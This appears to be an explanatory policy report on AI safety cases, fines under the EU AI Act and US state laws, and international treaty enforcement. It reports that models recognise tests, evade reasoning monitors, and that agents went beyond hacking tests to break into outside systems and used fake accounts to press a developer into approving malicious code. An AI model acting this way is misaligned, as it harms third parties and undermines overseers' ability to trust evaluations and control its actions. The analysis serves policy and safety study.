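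*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) quotes the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* as concluding that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was that test recognition might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of the model's behaviour. In November, OpenAI published a system card (a developer's account of how it tested a model) for GPT-6.2 Astra. Passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* report that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

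Good test results are hard to interpret when a model may have recognised the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which was then its usual practice, and tested the model without its cyber safeguards. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of the test. Either would produce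 the same clean results, so repeating the test can't show which is responsible.

### A safety case for one risk

Tests that find no problems prove little on their own, so a safety case combines them with other evidence. The following example uses invented numbers and covers only the risk that an AI agent breaks into someone else's computers while its developer is testing its hacking ability. OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face.

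The developer first claims that, across 10,000 test runs, the chance that any agent gets into an outside computer is below 1 in 1,000, a limit the regulator chose. The developer then describes the setting, which is one version of the model, runs of at most a day, and a test network with one filtered connection for downloading software. If any of these changes, the developer needs a new case.

The developer next lists the hazards. An agent might find a flaw in the filter, or staff might leave another connection open by mistake. An agent might also persuade someone outside to help it, much as Mythos 5 tried to do. The developer then makes sub-claims that address these hazards and gives evidence for each.

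| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely tries to leave the test network. | It made no attempts in 1,000 earlier runs. | It may have recognised those runs as tests. |
| The filter stops an agent that tries. | Security engineers attacked the filter 300 times and never got through. | The agent may be a better hacker than the engineers. |
| Staff stop an agent that gets past the filter before it does harm. | They caught all 100 escapes that the developer staged. | They may have been unusually alert during the exercise. |
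| The network matches its description. | Software checks the settings before every run. | Someone may change a setting during a run. |

The reviewer applies the 3/*n* bound to the first three rows. The agent might try to leave in up to 0.3% of runs, the filter might fail against up to 1% of attempts, and staff might miss up to 3% of escapes. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 9 in 10 million per run, or 0.9% over 10,000 runs. That is nine times the limit, even if all the doubts in the table are groundless.

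The multiplication also assumes that the layers fail independently, but an agent that can beat the filter may be good at avoiding the staff's attention too. If the agent tried to leave in 21% of runs, the rate at which Mythos 5 went beyond its test, the chance of at least one break-in could be as high as 47%.

The reviewer refuses the case. Changing the setting is easier than collecting more evidence, so the developer removes the connection and has staff copy the software onto the test machines before the runs begin. The main evidence is now an inspection that finds no cable or wireless link leading out, and it remains valid however good the agent is at hacking or at recognising tests.

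The reviewer still has to judge how likely staff are to reconnect the network by accident, without a good failure rate to go on. The reviewer approves the new case on condition that a second person checks the hardware before each batch of runs and that staff halt the runs after any alert. The developer has to give up tests that need the internet. The scientists who signed the October 2026 letter on AI and cybersecurity recommended starting with this kind of disconnection.

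The approval covers only these tests. The developer would need a different safety case to release the model, because customers will connect it to the internet.

### Inability, safeguards and behaviour

A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. The developer in the example relied on the last two arguments, because it was testing the agent for advanced hacking skills and could not plausibly claim that the agent lacked them.

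The simplest argument for safety is inability, because a system that can't do something won't do it by accident or at a criminal's request. Developers can support this argument by showing that the system fails hard tests even after testers have given it good tools, extra training and many attempts. But the tests have to be hard enough to show the system's limits. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its most difficult software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on other evidence, including some from Anthropic.

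This kind of argument can go out of date within months. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into it without human help.

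Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra passed the test in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra passed in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Henry de Zoete, chief executive of the UK's AI Security Institute, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was actively defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

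A developer could have argued, with decent evidence, that GPT-5.6 Sol was unable to break into a network like this. The same argument about the next models would have been wrong. Even for a single model, a dozen failed attempts would be compatible with a success rate of up to 22%. (For such small numbers, 3/*n* is slightly too high.)

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them, but they do mean the case for releasing such a model has to rest largely on its safeguards. To show that these work, a developer needs to have them tested by skilled attackers who know how the safeguards are designed and have plenty of time to look for a way around them. It also needs evidence that its staff act on alerts, which OpenAI's staff failed to do before the attack on Hugging Face.

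Safeguards are much less useful for open-weight models because users can remove them, so the developer has to rely mainly on showing that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. If models keep getting better at hacking, open release will therefore become hard to justify sooner than release through a company's own servers.

The argument that a system would not try to cause harm needs the most varied evidence. A developer might cite the model's behaviour in many situations, including real work, as well as its training records and studies of its internal workings. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November that no known method ensures that a model acts as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published three days later, also states that developers cannot yet guarantee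 this.

The directors' statement is a serious problem for anyone who, like Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, wants developers to guarantee safety. It is less of a problem for a safety case that only has to show that risk is below a set limit, because a developer can still collect evidence that bad behaviour is rare, or run the model in a setting where such behaviour would do little damage.

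### Anthropic's reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic's risk reports are among the closest existing equivalents to a full safety case. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

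Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, mainly concerning Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing. The report also claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe from several kinds of misalignment it doesn't know about. It lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow.

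The claim about covert capabilities is especially important. A company that looks hard and finds nothing catastrophic has good evidence that there is nothing to find if models can't hide misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence if they can.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR on 20 October, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk as of July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

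The reviewers described their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the access that METR's embedded team later received. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

In November METR reached a similar conclusion about a different danger, that AI could speed up research faster than society can cope with. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a companion assessment, METR noted that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations".

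METR had been more critical of an earlier report on the same subject, in which Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though this finding does not show that the conclusion is false.

If the risk is low mainly because models aren't capable enough, someone has to check again whenever a more capable model arrives. AISI's December result concerned another company's models and only one kind of ability, so it doesn't contradict METR. But it is a good reason not to apply a judgement about July's models to the following year's.

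### Is the standard unworkable?

This evidence could mean that nobody can meet the standard, so a law requiring proof of safety would stop frontier development. Vishwarupe and colleagues examined what Anthropic and outside evaluators published about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. They describe it as the most cooperative disclosure they could observe, yet outsiders still could not reproduce the safety claims. If METR finds Anthropic's August report far from adequate, a company that discloses less is unlikely to satisfy a strict reviewer.

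A standard that almost every model fails also doesn't help a regulator tell safe models from dangerous ones, because a failure is useful evidence of danger only if safe models often pass. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model in ten is dangerous and 99% of dangerous models fail. If 95% of safe models fail too, a failure raises the probability that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 10.4%. If 40% of safe models fail, it rises to about 22%.

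A failed safety case can also be read as providing the information the rule is meant to produce. A developer that can't show its system is safe has learned that it doesn't understand the system well enough, and the reviewer's reasons show what is missing. METR's reviewers made their "low risk" finding more useful by explaining that the risk was low because capabilities were limited. Anthropic now knows that it needs better evidence about safeguards and behaviour before capabilities stop being limited.

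OpenAI has already acted on an inconclusive result. Under its framework, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level, and it stepped up testing of its safeguards and security without waiting for proof. AISI's December results support the view that both Astra models are at that level, so OpenAI would have been less prepared if it had taken the lack of proof as reassurance.

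Some safety cases should also be able to pass. A weak model can pass because of what it can't do, and the tests on the disconnected network passed because the agent had no way out. The cases most likely to fail are those for very capable agents with internet access, which are also the agents people have most reason to worry about. The objection that the standard is unworkable is therefore convincing against a demand for guarantees, or for proof that a model is safe in every use, but much weaker against a rule that specifies a risk, a setting and a limit.

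However, such a rule would still block some models that are probably safe. In October, Anthropic and METR's reviewers both thought the risk from July's models was low, but the reviewers did not think the report could confidently rule out misalignment. A regulator would have allowed those models if it required only that the risk was probably low, but not if it required confidence. With more testing, the two standards might lead to the same decision more often, but legislators would still have to decide how much confidence to require.

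Regulators could also grant partial approval, allowing a developer to use a model inside the company or with a small group of customers when the evidence isn't good enough for a full release. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose something similar for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which they want to make authors weaken any safety claim whose evidence they can't show even in confidence. Partial approval would keep useful work going while the developer collected more evidence, but it would not help if the main danger came from internal use.

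Proof of safety matters little if a developer can fail to provide it and carry on anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. A company could not revise a legal requirement in this way, as it can a voluntary policy.

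## Do penalties change what developers do?

Four laws let a government punish frontier developers that break its rules: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The European and Californian laws already apply, and the other two take effect in 2027. All four allow penalties for withholding information, but none requires a company to prove that a model is safe before release.

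### What the laws require

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. It can impose fines, demand documents, test a model and order a developer to reduce a risk. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended parts of the Act but left the fines unchanged (European Commission, current text of *Article 101*).

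California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. In March, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed amendments that brought the RAISE Act closer to the California law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The California State Assembly analysis shows the same cut to SB 53 while it was still a bill.

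Illinois followed in July 2026 with a similar law that also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law with that requirement. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the audits begin a year later.

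| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models with systemic risk, normally those above 10^25 operations | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
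| Other main reports | Notice within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold | Safety framework, transparency reports and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Information about safety protocols | The same reports as California, plus an annual audit |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |
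| Who enforces | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general and Department of Financial Services | State attorney general |
| Proof of safety before release | No | No | No | No |

The EU comes closest to regulating the model itself, because developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk. But they can release a model without the Commission's approval. To fine a developer, the Commission must find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, so the burden of proof stays with the government.

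California can fine a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own safety framework (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but only large ones face this fine. A start-up with a very powerful model and little revenue could therefore fail to report an incident without risking it.

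The duty to follow its own framework could, in principle, make a company prove safety. If the company promises not to release a model until tests rule out a particular danger, it can be fined for releasing the model before then. But the company chooses what to promise, and the risk of a fine gives it a reason to make vaguer promises.

### When a fine is large enough

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the expected cost of breaking it is greater than the gain:

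chance of having to pay × fine > gain from the breach

Suppose a developer could make an extra $20 million by skipping a month of tests that its framework requires, with a 10% chance of being fined. The fine would need to be more than $200 million to deter it. A $1 million fine would not be enough even if the developer were certain to pay it.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). At that rate, the company takes in about $95,000 a minute, enough to cover California's maximum fine in just over ten minutes.

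| Maximum fine | Amount for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue | Time needed to take in that much revenue | Largest gain it would deter at a 10% chance of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, or a first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | About 10 minutes | $100,000 |
| Later violations in New York or Illinois | $3 million | About 32 minutes | $300,000 |
| California's and New York's earlier maximum for a first violation | $10 million | About 1 hour 45 minutes | $1 million |
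| EU | $1.5 billion | About 11 days | $150 million |

The EU's maximum fine would deter the developer in the example if the chance of paying were above about 1.3%. The American fines are per violation, so they could add up, but at a 10% chance of paying, the expected fines would exceed a gain of $20 million only after more than 200 violations. Restoring the old $10 million maximum would help only a little.

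The same rules can cost smaller companies a larger share of their revenue. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 17 hours. In Europe, the maximum fine is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €50 million could in theory lose 30% of it. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a fine that large is unlikely for a minor breach.

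### The chance of getting caught

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The paper predicts that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The guide to SB 53 by Singer and colleagues is more favourable to the law but also recommends ensuring that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

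Annual audits should make developers who break the law in Illinois more likely to be fined. If an audit raised the chance of paying from 5% to 50%, the expected cost of a $1 million fine would rise from $50,000 to $500,000, which is still too little to matter to a large company. The expected cost of a $1.5 billion fine would rise from $75 million to $750 million. Illinois has the best method of detection but a small fine, while the EU has a large fine but no compulsory annual audit of this kind. The Illinois audits are also limited because, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the developer keeps the full report and sends the attorney general a redacted copy.

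Many breaches are not deliberate. The OpenAI staff who saw an alert in June and let their evaluation continue were probably not weighing a fine against a gain. A large enough fine can still encourage a company to take more care. Suppose better monitoring costs $10 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a punishable breach from 60% to 10%. If the company always had to pay the fine, the monitoring would save it an average of $750 million a year with a $1.5 billion fine, but only $500,000 a year with a $1 million fine, which is too little to justify the expense.

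Monitoring also uncovers incidents that a company might prefer not to know about. The state laws partly address this by fining companies for failing to report an incident, so a company that reports on time avoids that fine. But Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that in Illinois the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. The period may therefore never start for a developer that doesn't search its records.

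### Losses other than the fine

A company that gets caught can also lose customers and staff, and it can lose lawsuits. If the developer in the example would lose $300 million in contracts as well as paying a $1 million fine, a 10% chance of exposure would cost it about $30 million on average. That is more than the $20 million it would gain by skipping the tests, so it would run them. Almost all of the deterrence would come from its customers, and the law would contribute mainly by helping them find out about the violation.

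OpenAI's behaviour after the Hugging Face attack suggests that these other losses matter. Before any state had sued over the attack, the company published a technical report, began isolating its tests better and asked California for stricter rules. SB 53's fines are unlikely to explain this, since California had concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. Fear of lawsuits, fear of damage to its reputation and genuine concern are all plausible reasons, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each one mattered.

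It is harder to tell whether customers left. Fortune reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly unchanged over the two months to the end of November, but the company says it is growing rapidly. Strong competition could also explain a slowdown as well as the incidents could. Customers probably care most about harm to themselves, so someone who uses ChatGPT to write emails may keep using it even after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website.

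Lawsuits can cover harms that the four laws don't. When California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, seeking court-ordered changes, at least eight states had already sued the company over harm to ChatGPT users (Boone, 2026). Florida's suit seeks up to $10,000 per violation, damages and the surrender of profits, and names both the company and Sam Altman personally (PPC Land, 2026). A personal judgement could worry an executive more than a larger fine on the company, although many companies insure their executives against such claims.

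Some gains are also hard to price. A company that expects the first superintelligence to be worth trillions of dollars might value a month's lead at several billion, which would make even the EU's maximum fine look affordable.

### Enforcement so far

No government appears to have fined a developer under any of the four laws by early December 2026. New York and Illinois can't impose fines yet, and the European Commission has been able to for only four months.

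SB 53 has faced one public test. In May, OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. Fortune's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the group counts at least three breaches in 2026. OpenAI is "confident" that it complies. It assessed the models under another of its frameworks, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control.

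If the Midas Project is right, the law got OpenAI to write a policy but not to follow it. Anyone could check OpenAI's published reports for the missing tiers, so a violation was easy to detect. But OpenAI would have to pay only if the attorney general went to court, and the maximum for three violations would be $3 million.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, but mainly under older laws. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed his investigation. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity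 failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

OpenAI says it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. The court has not yet decided the case.

Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue. If it counted a misleading safety promise once for each of a million users, the total would be $5 billion, or more than five weeks of revenue. A company can't plan around a penalty that uncertain, and may respond by becoming more cautious or by ignoring the risk.

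The suit also asks the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. An order to change how it tests models could matter more than the fines, because OpenAI could not pay and continue as before. But Bonta filed the suit four months after the attack, and OpenAI has released several new models since then. A slow case could end with an order designed for test systems the company no longer uses.

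California may soon have stricter rules to enforce. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reported in September that the governor had told state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI. On 18 November, two days after the suit, his office published *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

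### Federal power without a licensing law

The federal government has no comparable law on frontier AI, but it has used the strongest sanction so far. The June 2026 executive order includes a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that these measures work like a licensing system.

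Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days. If a company with $50 billion in annual revenue had to withdraw models that brought in a tenth of that revenue, it would lose about $260 million in 19 days, or 260 times California's maximum fine. Some customers would use the company's older models instead, which would reduce the loss, but others might move to a competitor and stay there.

A company can treat a fine as the price of a profitable breach, but it can't profit from a model that it has been ordered to withdraw from sale. It would struggle to hide a breach of that order, because a model with many customers is easy to find. The government can also order a withdrawal before anyone has proved in court that the company did something wrong.

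That speed makes mistakes more harmful. Customers lose a product they may depend on, and a company can lose hundreds of millions of dollars over a model that turns out to be harmless. A sensible government would hesitate to withdraw a model over a report filed three days late, so it still needs fines for small breaches. If fines are tiny and withdrawal is too drastic, companies can expect little punishment for most breaches in between.

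Companies also need to know how to avoid a penalty. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). A developer that saw what happened to Anthropic had good reason to cooperate with officials, but little guidance on how safe its model had to be. Supporters of licensing usually want published standards and decisions that companies can challenge. The federal approach has some of the force of a licence but lacks those protections.

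### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed voluntary safety commitments with President Trump. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*. It now has deadlines, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum standards for internal controls.

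A company that misses a deadline faces no set fine, but it may not feel free to ignore it. The same government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, so even its voluntary requests carry some threat. A company that publicly promises an audit and doesn't carry it out might also be sued for misleading people, which is part of California's case against OpenAI. In the autumn, the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceptive practices, was reportedly expanding an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

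These indirect pressures depend heavily on who is in office, so a law with larger fines would last longer. An administration that wanted faster AI development could stop using export controls this way and let the accord lapse without asking Congress to repeal anything.

The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, according to The Next Web. Neither restricting access nor taking a model off the market would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the models were still in testing. To stop a similar attack, a government would need the power to halt or change a company's internal tests.

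## Can countries check and enforce an agreement?

A government can halt a company's tests only if it has jurisdiction over the company. When an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026, the Australian government had no right to inspect the American company's systems or stop its agents. People who want international enforcement point to cases like this, in which the harm crosses a border but the victim's laws don't apply on the other side. They also argue that no country wants to slow down alone.

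Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed treaty proposals published since 2023 and found both arguments in them. Supporters of a treaty also note that the AI hardware supply chain is global, so even checking compliance will probably require cooperation between countries.

### The temptation to cheat

In this example with invented numbers, two countries each decide whether to slow down AI development. If one continues while the other slows, it gains a lead worth $100 billion and the other loses the same amount. Each country that continues also creates a risk with an expected cost of $60 billion to both countries, because the harm crosses borders. The table shows the results in billions of dollars.

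| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −160, B: +40 |
| A continues | A: +40, B: −160 | A: −120, B: −120 |

Whatever B does, A is $40 billion better off if it continues. The same is true for B, so both continue and each loses $120 billion. If both had slowed down, neither would have lost anything.

If countries A and B agree to slow down, each still has a reason to cheat, but checks can remove it. Suppose that whenever A catches B cheating, it does so early enough to start again itself, so that B gains no lead and each loses $120 billion. B can then expect to lose by cheating if the chance of getting caught is above 25%. In general, if a lead is worth *L* and the risk costs each country *h*, the chance has to be above (*L* − *h*)/(*L* + *h*).

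Checks could therefore miss most violations and still protect the agreement. But if the lead were worth $400 billion, the chance of getting caught would have to be above 74%. It would also have to be higher for a government that considers AI fairly safe. If B thought the risk cost only $5 billion, a lead worth $100 billion would tempt it to cheat unless the chance was about 90%. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is will therefore also disagree about whether the checks are good enough.

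### Reasons to refuse

Some objections would remain even if the checks worked well. Foreign inspectors in a data centre might see military work or trade secrets, and voters can't remove an international official who makes a bad decision. A government might reasonably want to keep the final say over a technology that its economy and its army will depend on.

An equal limit can also affect countries unequally. The United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power behind the world's leading AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to the UN scientific panel's figures in The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026). A cap on large training runs would stop the United States from using much of its advantage, while China might object that a freeze would make its disadvantage permanent. But this concentration also makes an agreement simpler, since two governments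 could cover about 90% of that computing power.

Cheating may be easier for some countries than for others. Independent courts and newspapers make it harder to keep a project secret, so a country that has them may be more likely to get caught breaking an agreement than one that doesn't.

A treaty might also lock in bad rules. A fixed compute limit, for example, gets looser every year as training becomes more efficient. Some proposals would let members or technical experts revise the limit. One would have members meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise it, and two researchers who study compute thresholds suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. But then a country signs without knowing what limit it will have to obey in five years, which strengthens the sovereignty objection.

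Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 study titled "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects". Treaties did better if they concerned trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms. This is evidence against a vague AI treaty, but slight evidence for one with penalties.

### What the treaty proposals contain

Most proposals in the review regulate training above a compute threshold, which is usually lower than the thresholds in national laws. The table compares California's law with four of these proposals, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil; Tolga Bilge; Robert Trager and colleagues; and the campaign group PauseAI. The last two columns show the chips and power needed to reach each threshold in about twelve days, assuming that each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

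| Proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Chips needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | 1 | 1.4 kilowatts, about as much as a hairdryer |
| Bilge | 10^23 | 100 | 140 kilowatts |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | 10,000 | 14 megawatts |
| California's SB 53, for comparison | 10^26 | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |

A low threshold covers more of the models that might be dangerous, including efficient ones. But a country could exceed the lowest limit with hardware that fits in a spare bedroom, and no foreign government would notice. Exceeding a limit of 10^25 operations quickly requires a site that outsiders have some chance of finding, although a country could use a tenth of the chips if it spent four months on the training run.

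Several proposals add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could train models. Bilge would set this threshold at 10^23 and ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25. A joint laboratory would give countries less reason to race one another, but it would also put the most powerful systems in one place. Scholefield and colleagues would apply the safety rules to the laboratory too.

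The proposals also differ in legal form. Under a framework convention, countries first agree on goals and general duties and then negotiate the details in later protocols, as they did on climate change. This makes the convention easier to join, but countries may never agree on the details. Two legal scholars who favour the idea, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, would therefore list the protocols in advance, with a timetable. The first legally binding international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, is a framework convention on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

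Other researchers think competition between the United States and China rules out a strong treaty for now. They recommend voluntary codes, technical standards and declarations, with different countries joining different initiatives. Governments mostly took this approach in 2026, and most respondents to the CFR survey expected governance to stay fragmented.

### One treaty, step by step

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty". It would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and they think it could work only if the United States and China joined. National AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold. Suppose they choose 10^25 operations, and a developer in Country A plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations on 10,000 rented chips.

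Country A first has to learn about the run. The treaty would require cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks do, and report how much computing power each customer uses. At full speed, this run passes the threshold after 12 days and finishes after 35, so a monthly report could arrive when training was almost over. Country A would do better to require notice before the run starts.

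Its safety institute then examines the model at intervals during training, with access to the model's internal workings, and may ask for a safety case. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and risk management. If the institute decides the risk is unacceptable, Country A has to make sure the developer pauses.

Country B now has to trust Country A's institute. It probably can't test the model itself, because Country A is unlikely to give a rival government full access to its most capable system. Scholefield and colleagues expect institutes to recognise one another's results and suggest that an international body could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion. Relying on Country A's institute seems to be the weakest part of the design, because the institute works for a government that may want its own companies to win. An international auditor could help by examining the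 institute instead of the model. It could repeat a sample of the tests on site in Country A, interview the institute's staff and find out whether the institute has ever ordered a pause.

If the developer ignores an order to pause, Country A can enforce it through its own courts and police. But the proposal provides no remedy if Country A refuses to do so. It gives member states "ultimate responsibility for enforcing provisions" and sets no penalty for a state that fails to enforce them.

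A complete treaty would need a series of responses to a suspected violation. Country B might demand an explanation, then an inspection within days. If Country A refused, other members could stop selling it chips. As a last resort, Country B could resume its own training. That threat was the only deterrent in the two-country example, but carrying it out would restart the race the treaty was meant to prevent.

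### Market access instead of inspectors

Trager and colleagues propose using trade to enforce an agreement. An international organisation would certify countries whose regulators meet a common standard, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The IDAIS participants in Beijing suggested a similar approach.

Aviation already works a bit like this. In 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration decided that Mexico's aviation regulator did not meet international standards and stopped Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States. Mexico changed its law and its oversight, and the restriction ended in 2023. American officials could assess the regulator instead of inspecting every Mexican airline, and the lost business gave Mexico a reason to meet the standards.

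A group of countries could begin enforcing an agreement without waiting for the United States and China by barring non-compliant systems from their markets, as the European Union's AI Act already does. If an American developer earned $10 billion a year in those countries and compliance cost $2 billion, it would probably comply even if its own government objected.

However, a trade restriction works only on companies that want to sell something. If the same developer expected a secret internal model to be worth $100 billion, it might give up the $10 billion. An army that builds AI for its own use has no customers to lose. The countries imposing the restriction would also lose access to some of the best models, including ones they might want for cyberdefence, and the developer's home government might retaliate with tariffs. Restricting market access is therefore a promising way to enforce rules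 on testing before release, but a poor way to enforce a limit on training.

### What one country can see of another

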